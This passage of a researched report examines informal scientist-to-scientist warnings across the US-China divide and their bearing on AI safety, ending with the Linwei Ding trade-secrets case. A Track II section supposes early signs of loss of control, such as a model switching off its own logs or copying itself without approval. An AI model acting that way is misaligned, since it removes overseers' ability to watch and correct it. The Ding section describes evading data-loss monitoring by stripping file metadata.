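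Holmes told RNZ (2021) that he handled the release because he had freedoms that Zhang, his Chinese partner, lacked. Holmes could publish at little risk, but Zhang had to supply the data and face the consequences.

Accounts of those consequences differ. The South China Morning Post reported that the authorities ordered Zhang's laboratory to close for "rectification" on 12 January, without giving a specific reason. Farrar gives the same date and attributes the closure to Zhang's defiance of the government. Zhang told TIME that there was no prolonged closure, and a colleague said the team screened more than 30,000 samples between late January and April. An Associated Press investigation, *How the search for the origins of COVID-19 turned politically poisonous* (2024), found that China's top health official ordered the laboratory closed as early as 6 January, a day after Zhang's memo urging the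 authorities to act.

If the earlier date is right, the first penalty came before the foreign release and cannot have been a response to it. In that case, officials penalized Zhang for warning his own government, or for having sequenced the virus at all. In 2024 he staged a sit-in after managers locked his team out of its laboratory, which the centre said it was closing for safety reasons. He described this as the latest in a series of setbacks and demotions since the publication, and after several days the authorities tentatively let him back in, according to Medical Xpress (2024).

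### Phone calls during the same outbreak

Several other Chinese scientists spoke to friends abroad in those weeks, with less effect. On 31 December Farrar saw a brief online notice about the Wuhan cases and texted Gao, an old friend. Gao rang back and said that the world would soon hear about a cluster of pneumonia cases and that the cause was not SARS. Farrar passed this on to two senior Wellcome colleagues on 3 January and told them there was nothing for the charity to do yet. The virus turned out to be a close relative of SARS. Gao's reassurance was incorrect, and the friendship had made it more convincing than a press release would have been. Farrar later wondered how Gao could have been so sure, though he believes Gao did what he could within the system.

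Gao also spoke repeatedly to Robert Redfield, the director of the American CDC, who knew him from an international network of virologists. The Congressional Research Service's *COVID-19 and China* dates their first contact about the outbreak to 3 January. Redfield told congressional staff that, in the first call, Gao described 27 cases linked to a Wuhan market and said he saw no evidence that the virus passed between people (Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, *Interview of Robert Redfield, M.D.*, 2022).

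Two or three days later Redfield had a description of the cases and noticed three family clusters. He asked Gao whether every member of a family had really caught the virus from the same animal. He also saw that Chinese investigators were counting only pneumonia patients who had been to the market, so every case they found was bound to have a link to it. Redfield had encountered the same mistake early in the AIDS epidemic. Gao looked elsewhere in Wuhan and called back a couple of days later to say there were hundreds of cases with no connection to the market.

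In this case, the recipient improved the warning. A written alert about 27 market cases would have given the same error more authority, and an official channel would have needed a way for the other side to ask questions.

Accounts differ on what Gao said next. According to a New York Times reconstruction in The Japan Times (2020), which relies on two people familiar with Redfield's account, Gao became emotional in a call on 8 January and said that the virus was spreading between people. In 2022 Redfield praised Gao as very forthcoming but said that he himself had only instinct, not evidence, to suggest human-to-human spread at that stage. Neither man raised the alarm publicly.

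Redfield passed on what he heard in the calls to a CDC team whose situation reports were available to the health secretary and the National Security Council. He also offered to send American experts. Gao said he wanted them but needed a formal letter for his superiors. Redfield sent one on 6 January, and the health secretary and later President Trump also asked, but no invitation came. Gao believed Redfield but did not have the authority to accept the offer.

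The two governments had also weakened the relationships around these men. In July 2019 the United States withdrew the last American doctor stationed inside China's CDC, and it later closed most of a Beijing office that had employed more than a dozen American specialists. Former officials told the Times that this deprived Washington of early information. A White House spokesman replied that even 100 people would have made no difference, because the Communist Party was determined to keep information from Americans. Redfield's account gives some support to both views, since Gao talked freely to a friend but his superiors then blocked everything that needed their consent.

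Researchers without official positions received only partial information. On 4 January Stanley Perlman of the University of Iowa texted a Chinese colleague about rumours of a coronavirus. The colleague told him to switch to an encrypted app, then confirmed the rumour and said that four laboratories had sequenced the virus. Perlman therefore knew it was a coronavirus a week before the genome was published, but he could not design a test from that. Birrell reports in *Leading US scientist* that Ian Lipkin of Columbia University has said a Chinese research partner told him of the outbreak in mid-December, which would be about two weeks before any public notice. This account rests on Lipkin's recollection, and there is no sign that the tip changed what anyone did.

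### American scientists and the gene-edited babies, 2017–2018

In the next case, Americans knew about a danger in China. He Jiankui, a biophysicist, earned a doctorate at Rice University in Texas, worked at Stanford, and returned to China in 2012 for a post in Shenzhen. In 2017 he began recruiting couples in which the husband had HIV. He planned to edit their embryos with the gene-editing tool CRISPR to disable CCR5, a protein that HIV uses to infect cells. The children could pass the change to their descendants, and most scientists thought it was far too early to try such editing.

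The biophysicist told many people. *The untold story of the 'circle of trust'* (Cohen, 2019) reports that a publicist who worked for him counted about 60 people outside the study who knew or suspected what was happening. The table draws on Cohen's investigation and on the Associated Press' *Could anyone have stopped gene-edited babies experiment?* (2018).

| Scientist | What they knew | What they did |
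|---|---|---|
| Michael Deem, Rice, doctoral adviser | Was present when volunteers gave consent in June 2017 | Said in 2018 that he had encouraged the work and taken a large part in it |
| Stephen Quake, Stanford, former supervisor | Heard of the plan early, and of a pregnancy in April 2018 | Advised against it, then urged proper ethical review |
| William Hurlbut, Stanford, bioethicist | Knew of the ambition from 2017 and suspected an implantation by autumn 2018 | Spent many hours trying to slow him down |
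| Matthew Porteus, Stanford | Heard in early 2018 that a hospital ethics board had approved the study | Argued against it for at least half an hour and told him to consult senior Chinese colleagues |
| Craig Mello, University of Massachusetts, company adviser | Heard of the pregnancy in April 2018 | Objected by email and asked not to hear more |
| Mark DeWitt, Berkeley | Saw a draft paper about the twins | Says he tried to dissuade him |
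| Pei Duanqing, Guangzhou | Heard of the implanted embryos some months before November 2018, according to two unnamed sources | Criticised the experiment strongly |

Deem's role is still in dispute. In *The US Scientists Who Knew About CRISPRed Babies*, Williams notes a 2022 report that Deem regularly received data on the research subjects. Deem denies this through his lawyers.

The scientists were often frank in their disapproval, but they expressed it only to the person concerned. Nobody on the list told a Chinese regulator or the press before the story broke. Stanford law professor Greely (2019) names seven academics who had hints or direct knowledge and said nothing publicly.

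Their reasons for staying silent were ordinary. Porteus heard nothing more after the meeting and assumed that he had succeeded and that Hurlbut was discouraging the plan. "In retrospect, I could have raised a hue and cry," he said. Hurlbut thought that staying in touch gave him some chance of preventing something foolish, a chance he would have lost by reporting the plan. *Why were scientists silent over gene-edited babies?* (Kofler, 2019) reports that others were unsure what the biophysicist really intended. The biophysicist had given them reason for doubt by warning in public talks that such experiments would be irresponsible, and when he visited Stanford in January 2018, he asked for advice without saying that the trial had already begun.

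Some reactions were warmer than the later statements suggest. When Quake heard about the pregnancy, he replied, "Wow, that's quite an achievement!", in an email quoted in Pulse Uganda's *Gene-Edited Babies*. *US Nobelist was told of gene-edited babies, emails show* (Choi and Marchione, 2019) reports that Mello told He Jiankui he was risking a child's health for no real medical need, but remained an adviser to He's company for eight more months.

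The twins were born in October 2018. The public learned of them on 26 November because the reporter Antonio Regalado found a description of the project in an official Chinese registry of clinical trials. None of the roughly 60 confidants had told the public.

Porteus's knowledge was incomplete, but he knew the aim of the experiment and that a hospital board had apparently approved it, which was enough for an investigator to start from. The warning failed because the people who knew would not take it further and had no obvious place to take it. *International Reporting Mechanism for Unethical Germline Gene Editing Experiments Is Needed* (Schaefer, Labude and colleagues, 2020) proposed creating an international channel for such reports. An American professor who suspected a Chinese colleague in 2018 would have had to choose among a university, a hospital and a ministry in another country, any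 of which might already have approved the work. George Church, a Harvard geneticist who was not one of the people told beforehand, believes the Chinese government knew all along.

None of them spoke up, so the consequences of doing so are unknown. Most of them suffered little for staying silent. Stanford reviewed its three researchers and cleared them without publishing details, while Deem left Rice after an ethics investigation. The friendship did bring Quake some trouble when the president of the Shenzhen university wrote to Stanford accusing him of giving instructions for the experiment.

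The Stanford scientists' reluctance to report a friend's misconduct is a poor guide to whether researchers would tell a friend about a fault in an AI training method, because such a warning helps the friend, while a misconduct report harms them. It is a better guide to how a researcher would act after learning in confidence that a friend's laboratory is doing something reckless, when reporting it would mean going over the friend's head.

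### The Log4j flaw, November–December 2021

Log4j is free software that Java programs use to record their activity. Volunteers maintain it through the Apache Software Foundation, an American non-profit, and companies around the world build it into their products. On 24 November 2021 Chen Zhaojun, a security engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba Cloud, emailed Apache about a serious flaw. If a program used Log4j to record a specially written line of text, Log4j would fetch and run an attacker's code. Programs record text such as usernames and search terms, so almost anyone could supply such a line.

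Chen followed the normal procedure of telling the maintainers privately and giving them time to prepare a fix. Bloomberg reported in December 2021 that he wrote to Apache again on 8 December, saying that people in Chinese chat groups were already discussing the flaw and urging Apache to hurry. Details became public on 9 December, and Apache released a fixed version the next day. The internet company Cloudflare later found an attempted attack dated 1 December, although large-scale attacks began only after the details were public. The source of the early leak is unknown. Attackers could use the public details against users who had not yet installed the fix.

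China's industry ministry said it learned of the flaw on 9 December from another cybersecurity body, 15 days after Chen's email to Apache. Later that month Chinese media reported that the ministry had suspended Alibaba Cloud for six months from a partnership for sharing information on cyber threats, because the company had not reported the flaw promptly. A Chinese regulation in force since September required software makers to report flaws in their own products within two days. Alibaba had not made Log4j, so it was debatable whether the deadline applied. The suspension was mild for a company of Alibaba's size, but it showed other security teams in China that the ministry expected them to report such flaws to it.

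All five steps worked, and the message carried the highest level of detail. Chen did not need a friend at Apache, though. The foundation publishes an address for security reports, and its maintainers could reproduce the fault, so neither his reputation nor his nationality mattered much. A similar address at an AI company would give strangers the kind of channel that friendship gave Zhang and Holmes. The penalty fell on Chen's employer, Alibaba, and the ministry's complaint was that Alibaba had failed to notify it, not that the company had revealed a secret.

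### The weapons laboratories in the 1990s

American and Chinese nuclear weapons scientists had a much more deliberate relationship. They began visiting each other in the late 1970s. In 1990 Danny Stillman, who ran the intelligence division at Los Alamos laboratory, toured Chinese weapons sites by invitation. In the mid-1990s the visits grew into a lab-to-lab programme. Los Alamos and its sister laboratories, Livermore and Sandia, worked with the Chinese Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's warheads.

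The American government approved this work, so it was not an informal channel, though it relied on acquaintances made during the earlier visits. The scientists kept to subjects of interest to both countries, such as verifying arms control agreements and guarding and accounting for nuclear material to prevent theft. In July 1998 they jointly demonstrated a system for protecting such material at an institute in Beijing. Because the topics were chosen in advance, scientists who knew some of either country's most closely held secrets could share detailed, practical safety information, which the Chinese side was putting to use.

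The programme ended the next year. In May 1999 a House committee under Christopher Cox published a report saying that China had stolen design information on seven American warheads. The Cox Report treated scientific exchanges as one of China's ways of collecting it. In April, American intelligence agencies had also concluded that China had obtained classified weapons information by espionage, but they listed contact with scientists, conferences, published material and China's own research as sources too, and said they could not determine how much each had contributed. *The Cox Committee Report: An Assessment* (1999), by a group of Stanford scholars, criticised the Cox Report for factual errors and unsupported conclusions. None of these documents shows that the work on guarding nuclear material leaked a weapons secret, but it was years before the two countries resumed cooperation on nuclear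 security, mainly through civilian agencies.

Wen Ho Lee suffered most, though he did not take part in the programme. Lee, a Taiwan-born American citizen, wrote weapons simulation software at Los Alamos. In 1994 Hu Side, a leading Chinese warhead designer, visited with a delegation and greeted Lee warmly. This surprised Lee's colleagues, because he had not reported meeting Hu on a trip to Beijing in 1988. The greeting became one of the grounds for suspicion when investigators looked for the source of a warhead leak. Los Alamos dismissed Lee in March 1999, and prosecutors charged him that December with 59 counts of mishandling classified files, but never with giving anything to China. He spent about nine months in solitary confinement before pleading guilty to one count, and the judge apologised for the way the government had held him.

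Lee had broken security rules by copying classified files to tapes, and he had concealed a contact he was required to report. But an embrace with Hu at an approved exchange also later counted against him, so scientists at the laboratories could conclude that even approved contact might be used against them. Many Asian American scientists took the case as a warning about their own position, two decades before the prosecutions of academics.

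### What studies of migrant inventors measure

These stories involve a few dozen people, but economists have looked for the same ties in data on hundreds of thousands of inventors. In *Ethnic Scientific Communities and International Technology Diffusion* (2008), William Kerr of Harvard Business School used inventors' names on American patents to estimate their ethnicity, so someone called Wang would probably count as Chinese. He found that foreign inventors cited American inventors of their own ethnicity 30 to 50 per cent more often than others, even among patents in the same narrow technical field.

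Kerr also found that when an ethnic research community in the United States grew by 10 per cent in an industry, output in that industry in the home country rose by roughly 1 to 3 per cent. Growth at home could have caused the emigration, so he tested for this using changes in American immigration quotas, which did not depend on foreign output, and still found an effect. The effect was especially strong in high-technology industries and for Chinese economies.

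*Brain drain or brain bank?* (2011), by Ajay Agrawal, Devesh Kapur, John McHale and Alexander Oettl, found a weaker benefit for India. Inventors there lost more knowledge when a colleague left the country than they gained from having a contact abroad. The exception was India's most heavily cited inventions, for which links to Indians overseas were particularly valuable. A warning about an AI failure is perhaps closer to the exception, since it is rare, specialised and hard to get from a nearby colleague.

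Both studies support the claim that technical knowledge spreads more easily between people with these ties, but they are weaker evidence about warnings. Patents are public, so a citation shows that an inventor noticed something anyone could read. A common surname is also weak evidence that two people know each other. A useful invention, unlike a warning, gives people a commercial reason to pass it on.

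### How closely the cases resemble an AI warning

Nobody owned the coronavirus, and anyone could inspect Log4j's code. Zhang and Chen each gave away something valuable, which in Zhang's case may have been the credit for a famous discovery. But neither gave a competitor the results of expensive private research, as an engineer who describes a training method might. Outsiders could also see the danger in January 2020 because patients were filling hospitals, whereas a failure in an unreleased model may not have harmed anyone yet.

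A closer parallel dates from 16 January 2020, when *The Lancet* sent Thijs Kuiken, a Dutch pathologist, a confidential manuscript about coronavirus infections in a Shenzhen family. One member had caught the virus without visiting Wuhan, and another was infected but had no symptoms. This was strong evidence of human-to-human spread, which China had not yet confirmed. Reviewers promise to keep manuscripts secret, much as employees promise to protect their company's research. Kuiken first asked the journal and the authors to publish. When they did not, he contacted Farrar, who alerted a WHO official without naming him. Kuiken also told the journal he would go to the WHO himself if nothing was public by that Sunday morning.

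Kuiken sent the WHO a two-page summary and the manuscript's conclusion, but not the manuscript itself. This was enough for the WHO to begin allowing for spread without symptoms in its internal discussions. He expected that journals might stop trusting him. China confirmed human-to-human spread on 20 January, so his message gave the WHO only a day or two's notice. But he had warned of the danger without handing over other people's data, and he had tried the authorised routes first. An AI researcher could often do much the same by describing a failure and its warning signs.

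These cases are a poor basis for estimating how often informal warnings succeed. They are famous because they ended in a pandemic, a scandal, a worldwide security emergency or a spy hunt. Friends who quietly fixed a problem over the phone had no reason to tell a journalist, and warnings that nobody sent left no record. The people who got through were also unusually senior. Zhang ran a laboratory, Farrar ran one of the world's largest medical charities, and Gao and Redfield led national agencies. Chen was the exception, but he had a published address to write to.

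## What AI researchers in the two countries tell each other now

American and Chinese AI researchers keep in touch, and much of what they discuss is already public. They often belong to the same university alumni networks, exchange papers on platforms such as the Chinese messaging app WeChat, and celebrate new models, according to PulseAugur's *US and China AI researchers maintain deep ties despite competition*, a machine-written summary of Viola Zhou's reporting for the news site Rest of World. American laboratories inspired Chinese ones, and American researchers have learned from DeepSeek's models and from Alibaba's Qwen models. Both companies have published trained models that anyone with enough computing power can run.

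Whether a developer releases its model's files affects who needs a private warning. An American researcher can download a Qwen model, test it for dangerous behaviour and publish the results without knowing anyone at Alibaba. A researcher in Beijing cannot examine an American model in the same way if its developer keeps the files private.

### WeChat, X and conference weeks

WeChat would be a convenient but risky way to send a warning. It does not encrypt messages end to end, so its owner, Tencent, which develops its own AI models, can read them, and the Chinese authorities can demand them. Stanley Perlman's Chinese colleague insisted on an encrypted app in January 2020. Group chats are even less private, since a message to fifty former classmates may reach employees of several competing companies.

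Some Chinese laboratory staff also post on the American social network X. When DeepSeek's R1 model became famous in January 2025, Chen Deli, a senior researcher at the company, wrote that its ranking "feels like a dream", according to Gizmodo's *I View the Impact It Could Have on Society Negatively*. Such accounts let outsiders contact a company whose core team has few American connections, though a stranger's message may have little influence.

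Researchers meet in person at conferences. ByteDance was a top-tier sponsor of NeurIPS in San Diego in 2025, and visitors to its recruiting booth included a University of Toronto graduate student who uses AI in biology, KrASIA reports. A conversation about a job can turn to what a laboratory has tried and what went wrong, without leaving a written record.

Chinese researchers are well represented at major AI conferences. The South China Morning Post reported that mainland Chinese institutions accounted for about 44 per cent of the contribution from the 50 most productive institutions at the International Conference on Learning Representations in Rio de Janeiro in April 2026. Because the figures cover only those 50 institutions, they don't show that China produced more than half of all the papers, as some social media users concluded after adding Hong Kong's 7.7 per cent.

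### Joint papers

Joint papers are easier to count than conversations. NeurIPS accepted 5,290 papers for its 2025 meeting (NeurIPS, 2025). WIRED found that 141 of these, just under 3 per cent, had authors at institutions in both the United States and China. If each had five authors, they would involve at most about 700 people. Some of these papers may reflect very little contact across the border, because a paper counts as joint even if only one researcher has posts in both countries.

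Such a small share helps explain why a professor can see little or nothing of the partnership that alphaXiv ranked first in the world. Ren Mengye, a computer scientist at New York University who handled communications for the 2025 conference, told The Wire China that he had personally seen "very few, if any" collaborations between the two countries (*The AI Science Separation*, 2026).

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 1.4 million AI publications from 2000 to 2025 to see whether collaboration is shrinking. They describe a peak in international collaboration from 2017 to 2021, then a split into rival networks from 2022. Marina Zhang, who led the study, told The Wire China that the partnership between the United States and China peaked in 2019 and that joint papers have made up a declining share of the total in recent years. The share can fall even as the number of joint papers grows.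 If joint papers rose from 100 to 120 while all papers doubled from 1,000 to 2,000, the share would drop from 10 to 6 per cent.

*Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel, 2026) compares how much each pair of countries collaborates with what the countries' sizes would predict. It counts the joint papers for each pair among almost two million AI papers published between 1990 and 2021. Its statistical model distributes collaborations at random while keeping each country's number of partners and total collaborations the same on average. A pair's score is the number of joint papers above or below the model's prediction, measured in standard deviations, the typical size of chance variation.

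In their data for 2021, France had 198 joint papers with Italy and 52 with Tunisia. Because Tunisia had fewer international collaborations overall, those 52 were almost 15 per cent of its total, while the 198 were about 5 per cent of Italy's. France was therefore a more important partner for Tunisia than for Italy.

By this measure, American and Chinese researchers worked together less than expected throughout 2000 to 2021, and the gap widened even as the number of joint papers grew. Citations followed the same pattern. The finding held in two alternative versions of the model.

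Political rivalry cannot fully explain the divergence, which began long before the China Initiative of 2018. Researchers also don't need a visa or an employer's permission to cite a foreign paper. Most of the world's largest producers of AI research also grew less connected to one another. Britain, Germany, Italy and France all worked closely with smaller neighbours but less with each other. Large countries may have enough good potential partners at home. But Britain and Germany moved closer to the United States, so size alone does not explain the pattern either.

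The same study found that researchers in Canada, France, Israel, Italy, Japan and the Netherlands were building stronger ties with both the United States and China. A warning could go through a colleague in one of those countries, much as the coronavirus genome reached the world through Holmes in Sydney and Rambaut in Edinburgh. The intermediary would have to understand the message well enough to pass it on accurately, and would be one more person who might decide to keep quiet.

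Writing a joint paper is still only weak evidence that a researcher has access to secrets. Academics write many of these papers for publication, so their co-authors learn the results only shortly before everyone else can read them.

### The dispute over access to NeurIPS in 2026

A mistake by the organisers of NeurIPS showed how quickly politics can disrupt these meetings. On 23 March 2026 the foundation that runs the conference published a handbook that linked paper submissions to American sanctions and referred authors to a broad government database. The database includes dozens of Chinese organisations, among them the AI companies Megvii and CloudWalk. Researchers at these organisations, and anyone who wrote papers with them, appeared to be banned.

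Two days later the China Computer Federation, a professional body, urged Chinese researchers not to submit papers to the conference and to stop helping with it, according to Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026). Some of those who withdrew their help worked in America, including Jiang Nan of the University of Illinois, who declined to review papers for the first time since 2020. On 27 March the China Association for Science and Technology accused the organisers of bringing "political hegemony into academic exchanges", according to Tang's *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization* (2026).

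The organisers reversed the policy within four days. In an apology on the conference website, NeurIPS (2026) blamed a miscommunication between the foundation and its lawyers, and said the database covered far more restrictions than the conference had to follow. The Wire China reports that the organisers had meant to apply only a list of drug traffickers and terrorist groups.

The reversal did not restore normal relations. The two Chinese bodies had withdrawn travel funding for scientists applying to attend, and the association still would not count papers accepted in 2026 when assessing scientists' work. One Chinese scientist told The Wire China that many colleagues would not submit papers for fear of seeming "politically incorrect" and harming their careers. Another was undecided, partly because co-authors in different places had different priorities and constraints. Meanwhile, national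 scientific bodies asked the organisers of Chinese AI conferences how to make their events more competitive.

These decisions affect friendships as well as publications. A researcher who usually sees a former classmate every December may lose the only week of the year when they can talk alone. A wrong link in a handbook put many such meetings at risk.

The 2026 meeting opens in Sydney on 6 December, with smaller gatherings in Atlanta and Paris. Researchers who cannot get an American visa, or don't want to travel to the United States, can go to Sydney or Paris instead. But having three sites also makes it more likely that old friends will attend different ones and not see each other.

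Some American academics had grown cautious well before the dispute. Ren said colleagues worry about whether to even give a talk at a Chinese university. A computer science professor at an American public university, whose research is all in the public domain, told The Wire China that he is very careful in dealing with people in China because he fears scrutiny.

### Visits to Chinese laboratories

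Foreign researchers and writers also visited Chinese AI laboratories in 2026. *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs*, one visitor's account in Lingua Sinica, describes technicians eager to exchange technical knowledge, especially with Nathan Lambert and Florian Brand of the newsletter Interconnects AI. The writer warns that everyone they met was trying to make a good impression, so the visits are a poor guide to what staff would admit about failures.

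*The Beijing News*, which covered the trip, quoted an anonymous source as saying that, apart from leading American companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, "our experience in technical practice is ahead of these ...". The remark may partly reflect national pride, but there is a real problem with using such trips to carry warnings. Independent experts can travel and speak freely because they do not hold the secrets of the most advanced laboratories. Chinese engineers would most like to question people who work at OpenAI and Anthropic, but those employees would have to be far more careful about what they say.

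Visitors can still learn things that make a later warning easier to deliver. After a day at a laboratory, they may know who runs its safety tests and whether that person has any influence over the rest of the company. Someone who later finds a fault can then report it to the right engineer instead of a general enquiries address.

Large public events offer similar introductions. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues visited the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July, and *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) draws on their visits to assess Chinese work on AI safety, computing and governance.

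### Concern that researchers voice in public

Chinese researchers speak publicly about the dangers of AI. DeepSeek researcher Chen Deli did so on 7 November 2025 at a conference in Wuzhen organised by the Chinese government. It was DeepSeek's first public appearance in almost a year, according to RTHK's *DeepSeek rep warns of huge job losses as AI improves* (2025). Chen was very positive about the technology but negative about its likely effect on society. Chen said AI might start to replace some jobs within five to ten years and could take over most human work within ten to twenty. TMTPost's *DeepSeek Researcher Warns of AI's Long-Term Risks at World Internet Conference* quotes Chen as saying that technology companies would then have to act as "defenders".

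English-speaking readers learned of the speech almost immediately, without needing a personal contact at DeepSeek. But Chen made a forecast about employment and did not report that any particular model had gone wrong.

Senior Chinese researchers have also spoken about risk. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* examines the views of Huang Tiejun, Zhou Bowen and Zhang Bo, on the grounds that leading thinkers influence Chinese policy. In June 2026 experts told WIRED that competition without cooperation could lead to cybersecurity disasters for both countries. Semafor's *Chinese AI firms scale aggressively to compete with US* (2026) reported that one of them, a scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, said AI "doesn't need a Chernobyl moment". Amid these public warnings, DeepSeek plans to at least double the size of every department, according to the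 same article.

American concerns reach China just as easily. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay on the risks of advanced AI. The next day AI Era, an influential WeChat account, published a summary for its readers in mainland China. Duff (2026), in *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse*, calls the summary faithful and earnest, and finds that Chinese technology media receive Western writing on AI safety surprisingly well. Researchers with ties to both countries sometimes address Chinese audiences directly. In 2024 Lilian Weng, a Chinese-born researcher then working as a senior safety specialist at OpenAI, gave a talk on AI safety to a Chinese audience.

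Public statements of this kind can make it easier to give a warning, because an engineer in San Francisco who has read a Chinese colleague's remarks on AI risk has some reason to expect a serious hearing. But a scientist who speaks freely about the future of humanity may still refuse to discuss last week's failed training run, since news of it may damage the company's reputation, which speeches about the future can improve.

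### Track II meetings

Organised meetings between non-officials allow more technical discussion. In April 2026 Steven Kelly, who later co-wrote the argument for a "habit of talking" between governments, travelled to Shanghai and Beijing for six days with Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network and Karson Elmgren of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. They went to discuss loss of control, the danger that AI systems become too capable and independent for people to oversee and correct. In *Ahead of Beijing* (2026), they say they travelled as researchers and policy practitioners, with no government role.

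Beall, a former Pentagon official, drew on Western and Confucian philosophy to argue for restraint. Elmgren, who once worked at OpenAI, explained technical ways to supervise complex systems, including several layers of monitoring, using AI to help people check other AI, and interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model. Kelly, a retired FBI agent, presented a method adapted from intelligence work, in which analysts decide beforehand which early signs of a crisis to look for.

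Kelly's method could make later warnings much more useful. If researchers in both countries had already agreed on a list of early signs of loss of control, such as a model switching off its own logs, a laboratory that observed one of them could report that item, and the recipient would know at once why it mattered. Researchers could draw up the list without any company having to admit that its own models had shown these signs.

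The three spoke at two forums, but they had some of their most substantive conversations in corridors, over meals and in private meetings. They met researchers, officials and industry representatives. Someone from a laboratory could mention a problem there without putting it on a programme. But the visitors had no unreleased model of their own to discuss, and even Elmgren, a former OpenAI employee, would not normally hear about the company's latest failures.

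The International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought senior Chinese and Western scientists together since 2023. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, participants proposed limits that no AI system should cross, including a ban on copying or improving itself without human approval. Because everyone has to be willing to sign a joint statement, it lists the kinds of behaviour that worry the scientists but not who has seen them. An engineer could turn the statement into tests, but would not learn from it which training methods produce the behaviour.

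Shared tests may be the most practical product of this contact, but they are becoming harder to maintain. An article on Fudan University's website quotes researchers at a laboratory called Nuwa, who warn that splitting the global AI community erodes the common standards, benchmarks and evidence that safe governance requires. Benchmarks are standard tests for comparing AI systems. If two laboratories use the same one, a researcher at one can tell a friend at the other to look again at a particular result without describing how either model was trained. Once each country relies on its own tests, the researcher has to reveal more for the friend to understand the warning.

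### Whether unpublished findings cross the border

Public sources are unlikely to show whether a researcher has privately told a colleague in the other country about an unpublished safety failure. Kelly and the other travellers name the kinds of people they met but do not report what anyone said in private, which is normal for such meetings. If they had published those remarks, their hosts might not have spoken to them again.

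Both people involved in a private warning have good reasons to hide it. A successful warning is also hard to notice, because the laboratory that receives it prevents the accident with a routine change, such as adding a test or adjusting a setting.

Finding no public record of such warnings would prove little about whether researchers had sent any. Suppose they had sent 20 in recent years, each with a 2 per cent chance of becoming public. The chance that all 20 stayed secret would be about two in three. With 200 warnings, it would be less than 2 per cent. The lack of a public record is therefore consistent with few private warnings or none, but would be surprising if warnings were common and even occasionally leaked. An anonymous survey of researchers would be a better test than a search of newspapers.

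Researchers talking shop may pass some useful information across the border without thinking of it as a warning. For example, a researcher might ask a former classmate whether a published training method works, and the classmate might reply that it made a model behave strangely and that the team gave up on it. Whether the researcher asks under what conditions the method failed, and whether the classmate feels free to answer, may depend on how each thinks an employer or a prosecutor would view the reply.

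## The Google trade-secrets case

The case of Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer at Google, gives AI researchers in America a reason to be careful about what they tell friends in China. In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of stealing trade secrets and of economic espionage, which means stealing them with the intent or knowledge that the theft will benefit a foreign government. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions but left the theft convictions in place. Accounts written between those dates describe Ding as an economic spy.

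### What Ding copied

Ding earned an undergraduate degree in Dalian, moved to California at 23 for a master's degree, and joined Google in 2019. He worked on connecting thousands of chips, including Google's own Tensor Processing Units, so that they could train one large AI model. According to The Wire China, which sent a reporter to the trial, he copied text and screenshots from Google's internal website into the Notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to his personal Google account.

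He uploaded the first 129 files on 21 May 2022 and nearly 600 by the end of July. By April 2023 he had uploaded 1,255 documents and about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies*. Prosecutors claimed 105 of these documents contained trade secrets.

Google's monitoring software looked for details such as a document's author or source folder. Pasting the text into Notes removed these details. The software that tracked uploads and downloads also had to record about six million events a day.

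### Two Chinese companies and a talent programme

A recruiter in China introduced Ding to six companies in 2021 and early 2022, with little success. In May 2022, the month of the first uploads, he had a video call with Yuan Ye, the chairman of Beijing Rongshu Lianzhi Technology, a data-security start-up. In June, Yuan offered him the position of chief technology officer at 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) a month. Ding accepted but stayed at Google.

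In August Yuan asked Ding to tell Rongshu's engineers about Google's internal website, and asked whether confidentiality rules applied. Ding replied that once a person had left the job, the rules covered documents but not knowledge. A researcher who described an AI failure to a friend from memory might rely on the same idea. The jury did not have to decide whether Ding was right, because the charges concerned documents.

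After OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, Ding and Yuan planned a business that would build large computing systems for training AI. They called it Zhisuan, or "smart computing", and asked private investors for $5 million to $8 million, but the investors declined. Ding left Rongshu in late April 2023 and took the idea to MiraclePlus, a Beijing start-up programme founded by Lu Qi, a former Microsoft executive. Prosecutors said his application included a video that passed off Google's technology as his own and a reference from an email account he had set up in a Google vice-president's name.

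Ding began approaching organisations linked to the Chinese state that autumn. He met Lingang Group, a state-owned company in Shanghai, and officials at a government-sponsored industrial zone in Chongqing. Zhisuan also agreed to apply for government research projects with an institute at a Sichuan university. At a public MiraclePlus event in Beijing in late November, he said in his slides that he had developed Google's computing platform and would "replicate and upgrade it" for Chinese conditions. Around early December he applied to a talent programme, which a Shanghai district government ran to attract skilled people. He wrote in his application that he wanted to help China develop world-class computing infrastructure.

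On 8 December, a Google investigator noticed that Ding had uploaded 66 files and called him in China. Ding denied having another job and signed a statement saying he had deleted any confidential files, and the investigator closed the case. Meanwhile, an intern was swiping Ding's badge at the office to make it look as if he was there. Later that month, Ding downloaded the stolen files to his own computer.

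A tip from outside the company about the Beijing presentation finally exposed Ding. Google cut off his access and went to the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI). On 6 January 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket, at least 18 officers broke down his door and handcuffed him at gunpoint while they searched the house.

### The charges and the trial

Prosecutors charged Ding in March 2024 with four counts of trade-secret theft. The attorney general and the FBI director both commented publicly on the case. In February 2025, prosecutors replaced the original charges with a superseding indictment. They divided the material into seven categories and charged Ding with one count of theft and one of economic espionage for each.

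Ding asked the judge, Vince Chhabria, to dismiss the espionage counts. At a hearing in April 2025, Chhabria said he was unlikely to do so, but that he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved another country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. He then let the counts go to trial. In an order quoted by Courthouse News, he found that the law does not require a foreign government to have sponsored the theft, or the thief to have handed anything over. The evidence included a company memo about partnerships with Chinese public universities and local governments, PYMNTS reported. The memo was about winning business, but its mention of public universities might alarm a researcher whose former classmate teaches at one in China.

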